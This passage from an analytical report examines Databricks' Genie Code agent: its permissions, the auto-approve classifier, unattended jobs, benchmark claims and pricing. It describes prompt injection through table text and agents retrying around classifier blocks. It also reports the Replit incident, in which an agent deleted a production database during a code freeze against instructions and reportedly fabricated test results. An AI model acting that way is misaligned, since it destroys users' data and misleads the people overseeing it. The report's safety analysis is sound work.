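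| Test data | Frauds found by current model | Frauds found by candidate |
|---|---|---|
| January | 150 | 140 |
| October | 90 | 145 |

If ZeroOps used only the January data, it would reject the candidate, even though the candidate is much better at finding current fraud. Aslam and colleagues don't explain whether ZeroOps updates the test data, so the team should check before relying on the result.

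Recent data is also flawed, because the company learns about many frauds only when customers dispute a payment, which may take weeks. Until then, these payments are labeled legitimate in the test data, so a model that correctly flags them appears to have raised false alarms.

A trial on live traffic can't quickly show which model finds more frauds either. If the company has 100,000 payments a month, including 200 frauds, and sends 5% of all payments to the candidate, the candidate will receive only about ten frauds in a month. This is enough traffic to reveal a crash or a flood of false alarms, but ten frauds are too few to compare how well the models detect fraud.

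### Whether an outside agent could do the same

Aslam and colleagues argue that general coding agents are poorly suited to this work because they often lack lineage and monitoring data and can struggle with the very long logs of Apache Spark, the software that processes much of the data on Databricks. They consider verification the hardest step, because "you can't give an external agent access to production data" and running code on that data could do serious damage.

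Databricks' own products contradict the claim about access. The SQL server mentioned earlier has let outside agents query Unity Catalog tables since October 2025, according to Microsoft's *October 2025* (2025). In September 2026, Databricks released a command-line tool that connects Claude Code and Codex to its gateway and adds the servers a company has approved. A Beta feature from August lets companies restrict what an agent can read on a user's behalf, even if the user can read the full data directly.

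Outside tools can also detect failures. Datadog's *Data Observability Overview* describes monitors that find bad data and failed jobs on Databricks. In August, Databricks added a Beta table that records pipeline errors and quality measurements. An outside agent with the right permissions could query this table.

The argument about verification is stronger. An outside agent could make a shallow clone with a single SQL command, but to test safely, the company would also have to give the agent an account that can write only to a test area and run its code on machines that can't reach other systems. The company would also need to decide whether the agent may send samples of card data to the agent's model provider. The same question applies to ZeroOps, because it uses Genie Code, which can send table samples to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

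An experienced team could build such a sandbox, but ZeroOps comes with one, which saves work and leaves fewer settings to get wrong. It is unclear whether ZeroOps is also better at finding causes and writing fixes. Aslam and colleagues don't report how often it succeeds at either, or how many of its alarms are false.

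## Permissions, approvals and the risk of harmful actions

Permissions, mostly in Unity Catalog, determine what Genie Code can access or change, and approval determines which of the permitted actions go ahead. For example, if an analyst can read the payroll table but not change it, Genie Code can't alter anyone's salary for that analyst, even if the analyst requests and approves the change. If the analyst can also change the table, a misunderstood request could lead to wrong payslips, and only the approval step might prevent this.

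### Permissions inherited from the user

Genie Code runs with the permissions of the person using it, so a company doesn't need to maintain a second set of access rules, and an intern can't use the agent to open tables that are closed to interns. The platform enforces these permissions on every query, even when the language model has misinterpreted the request.

The disadvantage is that the agent has broad permissions when its user does. Suppose an intern and the head of the data team each ask Genie Code to delete old test tables, and it mistakes `fraud_test_set` for one of them. The fraud team uses this table every month to test its model. Databricks blocks the deletion for the intern, who doesn't have permission to delete the table, but Genie Code may delete it for the head of the team, who does.

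The head of the team could have deleted that table by hand, but knew what it was for. Genie Code gets the same permissions but not this knowledge, unless a description, a lineage record or an instruction provides it.

People also collect permissions as they move between projects, and they may not know which ones they hold. One example is MANAGE, a privilege for administering tables and the schemas that group them. Until 3 August 2026, MANAGE on a schema had no effect unless the user also had a basic usage privilege on that schema. When Databricks removed this condition, some dormant grants became active, and the company recommended that customers audit them. An agent working for someone with such a grant gained the same powers.

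Genie Code uses the user's own sign-in for connected tools such as Gmail or Jira. If a manager can close any Jira ticket, their agent may be able to as well, unless an administrator has restricted the connection.

### From asking the user to auto-approve

Like the agent in the old Assistant, Genie Code asked before running code when it launched, according to Microsoft's documentation from March 2026.

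Databricks introduced auto-approve on 4 June. In this mode an AI classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to permit or block proposed actions. It was optional at first, and Databricks' *June 2026* (2026) recommended keeping it off for production data and shared resources. Databricks has since made it the default for first-time Genie Code users. The release notes for July, August and September don't mention this change, so its date is unclear. It is also unclear whether Databricks switched existing users to it.

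Parts of the documentation still describe the older behaviour. According to the page on pipeline development, Genie Code asks for confirmation before it runs a pipeline or does a full refresh. The data science page is more up to date and states that the agent "might ask", depending on the user's approval mode. An engineer who has read only the pipeline page may expect to be asked before a full refresh and find that it has already started.

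Users who don't want auto-approve can choose "Ask first" in the settings. Whenever Genie Code asks for permission, they can allow or skip that one action, or choose a rule for later ones:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ask every time | Genie Code asks each time it uses a tool |
| Allow in current chat | It can use this tool for the rest of the chat without asking |
| Always allow | It can use this tool in every chat without asking |
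| Auto-approve | The classifier decides for the rest of the chat |

"Allow in current chat" and "Always allow" apply to a tool, such as the one that runs code, and not to a particular command. A user who clicks "Always allow" for a harmless row count may also have allowed a later command that deletes a table. According to Databricks, these choices still apply after the user switches to "Ask first". An engineer who turns off auto-approve before working on production data should also check for old permissions, or Genie Code may still run code without asking.

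The main argument for auto-approve is approval fatigue. Databricks reported an average of 8.3 tool calls per task, so a person who runs 15 tasks a day would get about 125 approval requests. Few people would read the last request as carefully as the first, and many would soon click "Always allow". A classifier applies the same check to every request, so it may catch mistakes that a tired person would approve. The argument is weaker for someone who changes a production table twice a week and has time to read each command.

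### What the classifier permits and blocks

The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for. It approves whatever the task needs on things the user owns or has mentioned, and it blocks actions that go further. This is how the rules published by Databricks would apply to some simple requests:

| Request | Action | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did sales fall in `daily_sales`?" | Run a read-only query on the table | Approve |
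| "Drop `sales_old`" | Delete that table | Approve |
| "Delete the March rows from `sales_copy`" | Delete those rows | Approve |
| "Make this notebook run faster" | Delete `sales_old`, which the user never mentioned | Block |
| "Drop the schema `scratch`" | `DROP SCHEMA scratch CASCADE` | Block |
| "Fix the error in this query" | Give colleagues access to the table | Block |
| "Summarise these complaints" | Send the complaints to an outside service | Block |

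Databricks won't delete a schema that still contains tables unless the command includes `CASCADE`. With `CASCADE`, it deletes the tables too, so a user who thought the `scratch` schema was empty could lose forty tables.

The classifier also blocks production deployments, changes to stored passwords and keys, and force pushes, which can overwrite colleagues' work in Git. The documentation doesn't make clear whether users can unblock these actions by asking for them. Genie Code will delete data on an explicit request, but Databricks doesn't state the same exception for changing permissions or sending data to third parties. One of Databricks' sample prompts for jobs posts an error summary to Slack, an outside service, so an explicit request is probably enough in at least some cases.

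Requests that describe tables without naming them are harder for the classifier to judge. "Delete my old test tables" could cover `fraud_test_set`, since its name contains "test". The classifier would have to determine whether the user meant to include that table, and it may have little more information than the agent that wrongly included it.

Deleting things is an ordinary part of data work. Engineers remove duplicates and temporary tables, and companies sometimes have a legal duty to erase a customer's records. Blocking every destructive action would be a simpler rule, but people would probably turn the classifier off.

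Following the user's intent doesn't prevent the user's own mistakes. If an engineer types `payments` instead of `payments_copy` in a deletion request, the rules permit the deletion because the request names that exact table.

Genie Code can also carry out a correct request with the wrong code. Suppose an engineer asks it to delete the test payments from `card_payments`. There are 40 of them, all made with the same test card for €1 each. Genie Code runs code that deletes every €1 payment, including 25 from real customers. The classifier may well approve this, because the deletion affects the table the engineer named and seems to fit the request. The engineer could have caught the mistake by first asking how many rows would be deleted, since the answer would have been 65 rather than 40.

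Auto-approve lets Genie Code write to tables the user owns when a task calls for it, but a table isn't safe to change just because the user owns it. For example, the engineer who built the finance department's revenue table may own it, and a bad write would affect the dashboard that uses it.

When the classifier blocks an action, Genie Code receives the reason and looks for another way, such as a narrower version of the same step. After a block on `CASCADE`, it might try to delete the schema without that keyword and report to the user that the schema still contains tables. It might also try to delete the tables one by one, which the classifier should block too because the user named none of them. Retrying lets a long task continue after a blocked step, but the classifier can misjudge each new attempt.

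Databricks acknowledges that the classifier may approve unsafe actions and block safe ones, but it hasn't published how often either happens. Databricks says it tested the protections in its AI features with thousands of simulated interactions, including tests for harmful content and insecure code. It gives no results, and its description of the tests doesn't mention the classifier.

An agent may also mistake text in the data, such as a passage in a customer comment, support ticket or web page, for an instruction from the user and follow it. The classifier helps because it compares the agent's actions with the user's request, but it is no more reliable here than elsewhere. Databricks advises people to use Genie Code only with code and data they trust, which is difficult for a company whose tables contain many emails from strangers. Web search, which Databricks added in Beta in August, is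 off by default, but it also brings in text from the public internet when turned on.

### Automatic approval in jobs

Databricks calls auto-approve "a productivity feature, not a security boundary" and advises keeping it off for production data, sensitive workspaces or shared resources. Yet Genie Code labels it "Recommended" when asking for permission, and it is the default for new users. In jobs, Genie Code always uses auto-approve, and nobody can turn it off.

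The choice makes sense for unattended work. Nobody is there to click Allow at five in the morning, so a job that waits for approval may not finish before the finance department needs its figures. Databricks presents scheduled tasks as a way to get work done without staying in the chat, and users would have to stay if the agent kept asking for approval.

However, many of the jobs Databricks suggests for Genie Code, such as flagging anomalies in incoming data and preparing a weekly compliance audit, need production data. A customer who strictly followed the advice about production data couldn't use the feature for those jobs.

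Databricks tells customers to think carefully about which production data and shared resources the prompt can access. But the wording of a prompt doesn't limit access. The task has the same tools and data sources as an interactive session, including the user's connections to outside tools. A job with the prompt "Summarise last night's errors" may therefore be able to delete tables and send emails. The classifier should block such actions because they go beyond the request, but Databricks warns against relying on it to enforce security.

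Jobs also repeat, so rare errors add up. A company with 20 daily jobs that each take eight actions would have 58,400 actions a year. If one in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier approved it, about six harmful actions would run each year. This error rate is invented, and many jobs only read data, but a rate that would be a minor problem for one analyst could be a serious one for a company with hundreds of jobs.

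A smaller problem is that a retry may repeat actions from a failed run, such as posting a message or adding rows to a table, because each run starts a new chat with the same prompt. Users can instruct Genie Code in the prompt to check for earlier results first.

Databricks chose differently for ZeroOps, which waits for a person before it changes production systems. Snowflake's *Permission modes* gives a similar warning about Snowflake's own agent and recommends manual approval for overnight runs, because a stalled run is safer than a runaway agent.

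Customers can best deal with the conflict by separating read access from write access. Most of the suggested jobs need to read production data but not change it. If the account running a job can read the payment tables but write only to a results table, a wrong approval may produce a misleading summary, but it can't delete a payment. The account also needs as few connections to outside tools as possible, since an agent that can read the payments and send email could still leak them.

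### How Replit's agent deleted a database

In July 2025, an AI agent that had more access than it needed deleted an app's live database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building the app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software from plain-language requests. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

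The agent had also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results, according to AI Incident Database's *Replit*. Someone who reviews an agent's work afterwards by reading only its summary can miss the damage, so it is safer to look at the tables themselves.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", which he said "should never be possible", in a statement quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. He added that the company had backups. Replit recovered the data, according to a report quoted in the Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

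Much of the coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, quoted the agent's statement that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true. Masad's statement is more useful. An agent doing development work could delete production data, and Lemkin's written instructions didn't remove that ability.

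Under Genie Code's documented rules, two safeguards could have prevented this deletion. The classifier is supposed to block the deletion of data that the user never mentioned, so it might have stopped the agent. A development account with no rights to the production database would have made the deletion impossible. One incident with a different product can't show how likely such a mistake is in Genie Code, but a Databricks customer who gives an agent unnecessary rights takes the same kind of risk.

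### Narrow accounts and ways to undo mistakes

Databricks has recently added several ways to limit the permissions of users, and therefore of their agents. On 22 July, it released a Public Preview of a feature that lets users work under a role, with only that role's permissions instead of all those they have accumulated. An engineer could take a role that can read production tables but write only to a development area, and then open Genie Code. The same limits should apply to the agent, because it works with the user's permissions. However, Databricks' announcement doesn't mention Genie Code, so the restriction is worth testing on a table that nobody needs.

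Companies can also limit which changes an account can make to a table. The older MODIFY privilege covers adding, changing and deleting data, as well as changing the table's structure. On 24 August, Databricks introduced separate INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE privileges in Beta. For example, a nightly job that records its findings in a table called `daily_checks` only needs to add rows, so its account could have INSERT without the other two. The account shouldn't own the table, because owners have all these rights.

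Another Beta feature, added on 8 September, lets a company stop specified people from changing who has access to data, even data they own. Databricks says the denial overrides any permission. The denial would stop an agent from sharing a salary table with the wrong department, whatever the classifier decided, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the table.

Test copies and code review, described in earlier sections, add further protection if the agent can't bypass them. But if Genie Code runs a command directly on a production table, colleagues have no proposed change to review. Teams that rely on review should therefore let only their deployed pipelines, not engineers' everyday accounts, write to production tables.

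Some mistakes are reversible. Users can restore a dropped managed table, one whose files Databricks manages, with `UNDROP TABLE` for seven days by default. In the earlier example, if Genie Code deletes `fraud_test_set` on 2 October and the fraud team next needs it on 20 October, the default period will have ended on 9 October. Since June, customers have been able to extend the period to up to 30 days through a feature that Databricks announced as a Public Preview. They can also set it to zero to save on storage, in which case a dropped table is gone immediately.

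`UNDROP` doesn't restore rows that an agent has deleted from an existing table. To recover the 25 real €1 payments, the engineer would have to go back to an earlier version of `card_payments`, which works only while Databricks still has the old files.

Databricks has also made deleting a pipeline in Unity Catalog less harmful. Since 25 September, the deletion normally leaves the pipeline's tables in place. People can still query them, but the tables don't update until someone moves them to an active pipeline. A dashboard that uses them would keep working while its figures went out of date, so the team may need a stale-data alert to notice.

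Databricks' documentation makes users responsible for reviewing Genie Code's results. The responsible user is usually obvious in a chat, but when a job has run every night for a year, the person who wrote its prompt may have moved to another team. Each run leaves a conversation that shows what the agent did, but someone has to read it. It makes sense to name a reviewer for every job that can change data, and to have them check it at least once a week, while a deleted table can still be recovered under the default setting.

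## How well it performs in tests

Databricks has published results from two tests it ran on Genie Code, in March and July 2026, using tasks that outsiders can't inspect. Genie Code beat the best rival by 45 percentage points in March but by only 4.5 in July.

### The March result

At the launch, Databricks announced that Genie Code had succeeded on 77.1% of "real-world data science tasks", more than double the 32.1% for leading coding agents. According to Amit Chowdhry's launch report for Pulse 2.0 (2026), the figures came from internal benchmarking against a single leading coding agent equipped with Databricks' MCP servers. Without the connection to Databricks that these servers provide, that agent could hardly have reached the data.

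Databricks didn't publish the number of tasks in the test, examples of them, the rival's name or model, the time each agent had, or how it judged success. It is also unclear which servers the rival could use. An agent connected only to the SQL server can run queries but has to work out for itself which tables to trust.

The scoring method could greatly affect how Genie Code compares with a general agent. Suppose a task asks for a model that predicts which customers will leave. Genie Code routinely records its experiments in MLflow, while a general agent may do so only when asked. If the test required those records as well as accuracy on new data, the general agent would fail with some good models.

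Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even with only 50 tasks, a gap of 45 points would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. But a real gap need not come from better context. Heise reported at the launch that Genie Code divides its work among several models, and the choice of models may also have helped.

In June, Powell and colleagues repeated that Genie Code finishes data science tasks "far more often than a generic coding agent", but gave no figure.

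### The claim of over 90%

Databricks has reported a higher score for Genie, a separate question-answering product. In *Pushing the Frontier for Data Agents with Genie*, a post dated 8 May 2026, Databricks reported that Genie was over 90% accurate on an internal benchmark of data analysis tasks, compared with 32% for a leading coding agent. That result is not evidence that Genie Code can build pipelines or train models with 90% accuracy.

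The 32% reported in May looks like the March baseline of 32.1%, rounded. Databricks doesn't confirm this, and it called the tasks "data science" in March and "data analysis" in May. It may have reused the baseline, or two rivals may have happened to get similar scores on different tests. Until Databricks clarifies this, the rise from 77.1% to over 90% isn't reliable evidence that Genie Code improved.

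According to the May post, context accounted for only part of Genie's advantage. A specialised search improved Genie's ability to find tables by up to 40% on Databricks' own benchmarks. Genie also used different models for different steps, and it made several attempts at the same question and combined the findings. A general coding agent could also combine several attempts. In an independent test, *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) found that the best agent was right 57% of the time on a single try, while the chance of at least one right answer in five tries reached 70%. The agent would still have to recognise which of its answers was right.

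### The July evaluation

On 23 July, Databricks published a much fuller test. Its research team tested Genie Code and three unnamed coding agents from major AI labs on 401 self-contained tasks taken from the company's own use of Genie Code. According to Databricks, the tasks included finding the right tables and notebooks, writing and changing code, debugging, explaining existing code and looking up exact numbers.

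The coding agents used the latest models and connected to Databricks through MCP. Each ran in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and rules. Every agent had 20 minutes per task, and running out of time counted as a failure. A judge graded each answer on whether it was correct and useful.

| Agent | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 401 | Average cost per task | Cost per correct answer |
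|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Code | 76.6% | 307 | $0.55 | $0.72 |
| Coding Agent 1 | 72.1% | 289 | $1.09 | $1.51 |
| Coding Agent 2 | 55.9% | 224 | $0.91 | $1.63 |
| Coding Agent 3 | 56.1% | 225 | $1.16 | $2.07 |

Databricks published the accuracies and average costs, and the other two columns are calculated from them. The costs are Databricks' estimates of what a user would pay. Half of Genie Code's tasks cost $0.34 or less, and the most expensive cost $3.87. About 16% of its tasks cost more than a dollar, compared with 33% to 40% for the other agents. A single task cost $9.49 with one of those agents.

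The post gives no run times, but it attributes much of the poor accuracy of Agents 2 and 3 to timeouts, often caused by queries that scanned very large tables without a limit.

Databricks also doesn't give accuracy by type of task. It writes that the rivals struggled most when a request didn't name the tables, but readers can't tell whether Genie Code was better or worse than them at debugging, for example. The post's task types don't include training a model or building a dashboard, so the July test can't confirm the March claim about data science.

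Genie Code's lead has since fallen from more than double. It gave about 6% more correct answers than Agent 1 and about 37% more than the other two. The tasks were different and the rivals' models were probably newer, so the results don't show how much of the change came from better coding agents.

### What could have widened or narrowed the lead

With 401 tasks, a score of 76.6% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The lead of about 20 points over Agents 2 and 3 is far too large to be due to chance. The 4.5-point lead over Agent 1 is less certain. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, that lead would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance alone could explain it.

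But both agents did the same tasks, so they can be compared more precisely by looking only at the tasks that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there were 60 of these, and Genie Code got 39 right and the other agent 21. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. If there were 140, split 79 to 61 in Genie Code's favor, the chance would be about 15%. Both splits give the same lead of 18 tasks, and Databricks hasn't published the actual split.

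A bigger worry is that all 401 tasks come from people who had chosen to use Genie Code. An employee who has learned that it is good at SQL and poor at reorganising a large program will use it for the SQL but not for the program, so a test built from such sessions favours Genie Code. The test could instead be biased against the agent if the team deliberately picked sessions in which it had failed, but the post doesn't explain how the team chose the sessions. Databricks' own staff also use its platform heavily, so the agent has much more query history to guide it than it would at a company that has just moved its data to Databricks.

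Some answers may also have been in the workspace before the test. When an employee first asked one of these questions, Genie Code probably ran queries that entered the query history. If Databricks later ran the test in the same workspace, Genie Code could have found its earlier work through search and memory.

Tencent took precautions against this in a private test of its own data agent, described in *SiriusDeliver* (2026). The 200 test cases came from real requests on the company's cloud, but the researchers kept them separate from the past runs that the agent had learned from. They also froze the agent's skills and the metadata before the test. Databricks mentions no such separation. It did turn off Genie Ontology, because not all customers had it yet. This removed one way for old answers to reach the agent, but it may also have lowered Genie Code's score.

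Databricks calls the judge "independent" without explaining whether it was a person, a language model or an outside firm. Random mistakes by a judge make a lead look smaller. For example, if two agents are right 80% and 60% of the time, and the judge gets one grade in ten wrong, their scores will be 74% and 58%. A biased judge is a bigger concern, because if it favored the way Genie Code presents its results, 18 wrongly accepted answers would be enough to create the whole lead over Agent 1.

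This is why testers usually compare a model judge with a person. Ma and colleagues did so for 30 failed runs, and the model and the human reviewer agreed fully on 20. Both were sorting failures by cause, which is harder than telling right from wrong, so a judge like the one in July may well do better. Databricks could settle this by publishing how often its judge agreed with a person.

The 20-minute time limit hurt Agents 2 and 3. If 60 of Agent 2's 177 failures were timeouts, and it would have solved half of those tasks with an hour for each, its accuracy would rise from 56% to 63% and Genie Code's lead over it would fall from about 21 points to 13. The limit is generous for someone waiting at a screen, but an overnight job could take longer. A customer could also add a line to the agent's instruction file telling it to try queries on a small sample first. It is unknown whether Databricks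 gave the rivals any such instructions.

The agents had unequal context by design, and Databricks credits Genie Code's lead to its search over the catalog and its memory of the tables people use. This is a fair way to compare the products as customers would get them, but it doesn't show that context caused the lead, because the agents also had different harnesses and possibly different models. Databricks could test this by running Genie Code without its search and memory, or by giving a coding agent the same search.

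The July test was clearly better designed than the March one. It included three rivals, which makes it less likely that Databricks picked a weak opponent, and a mix of tasks, which makes it harder to win by being good at one thing. The remaining doubts are mostly about decisions that only the company could see, such as which sessions Databricks turned into tasks. Nobody else can repeat the test, because the rivals are anonymous and the tasks are private.

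### Benchmarks from outside Databricks

Researchers elsewhere have built many tests for data agents. None of the results below includes Genie Code, but they cover the kinds of models and coding agents it competes with. Some of the models come from companies that also supply models for Genie Code.

The benchmark closest to Genie Code's pipeline work is *ELT-Bench* (2025). Agents have to build 100 complete pipelines, which load data from 835 source tables into a warehouse and turn it into 203 finished tables. When the benchmark appeared, an agent with Claude Sonnet 3.5 loaded the data correctly in 37% of the tasks and got 1% of the finished tables right. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness. The share of tasks with correctly loaded data rose to 96%, and the share of correct finished tables rose to 22.66%.

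They then checked 660 columns that the grader had rejected and found that a third had failed because of the benchmark itself, which had vague specifications, wrong answer keys or a grading program that was too strict about formats such as percentages. With a corrected grader and the unreliable columns removed, the same agent got 32.51% of the finished tables right. A grading fault of that size could easily hide or create a lead of 4.5 points. Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, so current agents may do much better.

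*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also tests pipeline work, including changing existing pipelines to meet new business requests. GPT-5 leads its early 2026 leaderboard with a 20% success rate, but these results are similarly dated. *DataClawEval* (2026), the public companion to Tencent's private test, is more recent. It has 100 tasks across five data engines, and scores vary greatly between engines. Every agent scored above 74 on MySQL, a common database, but none scored above 69.8 on HiveSQL, a less common dialect. A good score on one platform may therefore not carry over to another.

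Spider 2.0, a well-known test of writing SQL, has become less useful. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on its Snowflake version has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%, and that an audit found errors in 62.8% of the released answer queries. A system can earn points by making the same mistakes as the answer writers. DABstep has about 450 questions that require an agent to cross-reference documents. According to Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, the organisers have stopped checking new entries while they prepare a second version.

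In newer benchmarks, agents must find the data as well as query it. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) places agents in a file system with an average of 980 related files and gives them questions that don't name any of the files. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) requires agents to choose among up to 166 databases and often to combine several. Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work for the data-agent company TextQL, simulated a New York food delivery business with 81 million orders and 235 tables. Agents investigate the tables and then act, for example by banning fraudulent accounts, and the simulation calculates how much money each action would have saved or cost.

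| Test | Number of tasks | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataClawEval | 100 | Average score of 74.9 out of 100 | GPT-5.5 |
| CODA-BENCH | 1,009 | 61.1% of answers correct | GPT-5.5 |
| Data Agent Benchmark, by Ma and colleagues | 104 | 57% correct on one try | GPT-5.5 |
| Argo-Bench | 210 | 34.8% of tasks solved | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| ELT-Bench-Verified | 100 | 32.51% of finished tables correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
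| DSABench | 815 | 16.99% of workflows correct | Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi |

Genie Code is not necessarily better than all the other agents in this table, despite its score of 76.6%, because benchmark designers often choose hard tasks on purpose. For example, Zhang and colleagues had language models rewrite questions that were too easy for other models. Databricks' test includes everyday requests, on which a rival also scored 72.1%.

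In the independent tests, the cost of a task varied with the model and the harness, even when accuracy was similar. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had similar scores, 51.8 and 49.5, and took almost the same number of steps, but a task cost $2.71 with Astra and $0.49 with Sol. With GPT-5.5, Zhang and colleagues estimated a cost of $1.39 per task in OpenAI's own coding tool and $0.39 in a simple research harness, with almost equal accuracy. Databricks argues that differences in cost between the agents it tested must come from efficiency because all of them had models of the same tier, but these results allow other explanations. Genie Code could be cheaper because it finds tables faster, as Databricks believes, or partly because it sends easy steps to cheaper models.

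### Whether missing context is the bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues tested a claim close to Databricks' argument that general agents lack context. They ran agents on 119 hard tasks, once in the full file system and once with the exact locations of the right files in the prompt. With the locations, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 improved from 45.4% to 73.1%, and another agent with GPT-5.5 improved from 44.5% to 68.9%. Pointing agents to the right data removed about half of the failures, and the rest came mostly from analysing the data incorrectly.

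The difficulty came more from how similar the files were than from how many there were. Accuracy was lower where relevant files made up a smaller share of a collection, but the number of files by itself had no clear effect. A retailer with three tables called `sales_final`, `sales_all` and `sales_net_daily` has the same kind of problem, and good descriptions should help.

Ma and colleagues got a very different result. Their agents normally received descriptions of the databases and hints about faults in the data, such as a book having the ID `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in another. Removing the descriptions and hints changed accuracy by at most 5 points. The agents made more tool calls and found most of the missing information themselves. Choosing the wrong data accounted for only 11% of the wrong answers, while a faulty plan accounted for 31% and faulty code for 57%.

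The hints sometimes led to wrong answers. In one case, an agent replaced a correct answer with a wrong one because of a hint about damaged IDs that applied to other questions. Genie Code could make the same mistake with a team's instruction file, which it also receives whether or not the contents are relevant.

The two results can be reconciled because most of the databases that Ma and colleagues used have fewer than 30 tables, which leaves little to search. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) also reports that its agent chose tables with an average score of 95.8% when the databases were small and clean. The paper concludes that such tests don't capture how hard it is to search at scale, so it also uses a version of KramaBench, a set of data science tasks, in which the astronomy collection alone has about 1,500 tables. Databricks' argument is therefore stronger for a company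 with 100,000 tables than for one with 30.

An agent must also combine the sources it finds. Luo and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the vocal types in a song that shares its title with a certain film. The agent has to find the film and song databases, get the title from the first and use it to search the second. In a test of this planning, the best system chose exactly the right databases in 60.55% of tasks, but got both the databases and the plan for combining them right in at most 34.66%. When agents also had to run the queries, the best setup completed only 16.99% of the workflows.

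When a request was ambiguous, asking the user one well-chosen question raised the share of cases with the right sources by about 40 percentage points. Genie Code also asks such questions, but the tasks in Databricks' July test were self-contained, so asking probably did little to raise its score.

Some of the missing context is about the business rather than its tables. In one group of Argo-Bench tasks, agents must decide where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra made the cuts where the bonuses bought the fewest hours of work. But the company pays bonuses mainly to avoid higher pay rates at busy times, so the plan would have lost $86,281. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out this purpose from the data and saved $3.09 million. When the prompt explained what the bonuses were for and that the company had randomly withheld some of them, the agents' average score rose from 18.5 to 61.7.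 This supports Databricks' argument, although a manager could give any agent the same context in two sentences.

In another task, agents had to count the location reports that couriers' phones had sent. Idle phones reported every half hour, but the data warehouse kept only one report an hour. Of 47 completed runs, 46 gave counts too far off to pass. GPT-6 Astra detected the gap, wrote that its figure might not be the number of reports sent, and submitted it anyway. Anyone at the company who knew about the missing reports could have warned the agents with one line in the table's description.

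The models' forecasts were also overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so only 44.8% of the time. More context may not fix that, so a team that uses an agent for forecasts should compare the agent's past ranges with the actual results.

These results partly support Databricks' claim. Agents do fail for lack of context, especially in large collections of similar data, but they also often fail when they have it. None of the tests compares Genie Code's way of supplying context with giving a general agent the same information.

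Databricks or a customer could test Genie Code on the simulated delivery company, which is public and comes with instructions for loading it into Delta Lake, the table format that Databricks uses. But the tables would have no query history, which is one of the signals Genie Code relies on. A fairer comparison might first let people work with the data for a few weeks and then give every agent the same records of that work.

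### Quotient AI and continuous evaluation

A test result applies to one version of an agent, and Genie Code changes often. The models affect results most. In the Argo-Bench tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12.8 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, a gap almost three times Genie Code's July lead over Agent 1. Databricks therefore needs to keep testing the agent, and it bought the start-up Quotient AI in March to help.

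According to Databricks, Quotient's software measures the quality of an agent's answers, detects when quality drops after a change and identifies the causes of failures. The results feed a reinforcement learning loop, which trains a model by rewarding good output. Quotient's founders previously led work on the quality of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant.

Hanlin Tang told SiliconANGLE that the hard part is finding out why an agent failed. An agent may use several tools, a memory and more than one model, and the mistake can happen in any of them. Quotient trains custom models that read the record of an agent's actions and identify the step that went wrong, such as a call to the wrong tool.

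Suppose a user asks for last month's revenue. The agent searches the catalog, picks `sales_all`, writes a correct query and reports a total that includes refunds. A grader that checks only the total can mark it wrong, but a model that examines each step could trace the error to the choice of table rather than the SQL. Databricks would then know to improve the search, and training could reward the agent for choosing `sales_net_daily` in similar cases.

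Training with an evaluator works only as well as the evaluator. Programmers can often check an agent's code with automatic tests, but Databricks lists the lack of such tests as one of the main challenges for data agents. A new question from a customer comes with no answer key. If the evaluator gives higher scores to answers that look thorough, the agent will learn to make its answers look thorough. User feedback has the same weakness, because a user who accepts a believable but wrong total rewards the mistake.

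Tang also wanted monitoring to continue after an agent goes into use, since its mistakes change as its surroundings change. This could help with complaints like the one in April, when a team reported that Genie Code had suddenly become worse. Databricks could use daily measurements to check whether quality had fallen for everybody, which would suggest a faulty update, or only for customers with a certain setting.

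Genie Code scored 77.1% in March and 76.6% in July, but the tasks were different, so the scores don't show whether it improved. Running the 401 July tasks again on each new version would show this, and Databricks has promised to keep publishing what it learns from its evaluations. In March, Databricks was still planning to integrate Quotient into Genie Code. The July post doesn't mention Quotient, and Databricks hasn't explained whose sessions feed the training loop.

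## Price, use and competing products

For its first four months, Genie Code cost customers little beyond the computing resources that its code used. Databricks began charging for the language models on 8 July 2026. Microsoft had announced in June that the charges would start on 6 July.

### What Databricks charges for

Databricks measures use of its platform in Databricks units (DBUs), whose price depends on the service and the region. Each user gets 150 free DBUs of model usage a month, which Databricks values at $10.50 ($0.07 each) in the eastern United States. The customer pays for any model usage beyond that.

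The other Genie products became billable on the same day, but a week later Databricks stopped charging for Genie One and Genie Agents and then reversed the earlier charges. Both are free for human users until 31 January 2027. Genie Code stayed billable, with a 25% discount until the same date. According to Databricks' *Monitor and understand your Genie cost*, the discount lowers the number of DBUs, not their price, so work that appears as 75 DBUs in January will appear as 100 in February and cost a third more.

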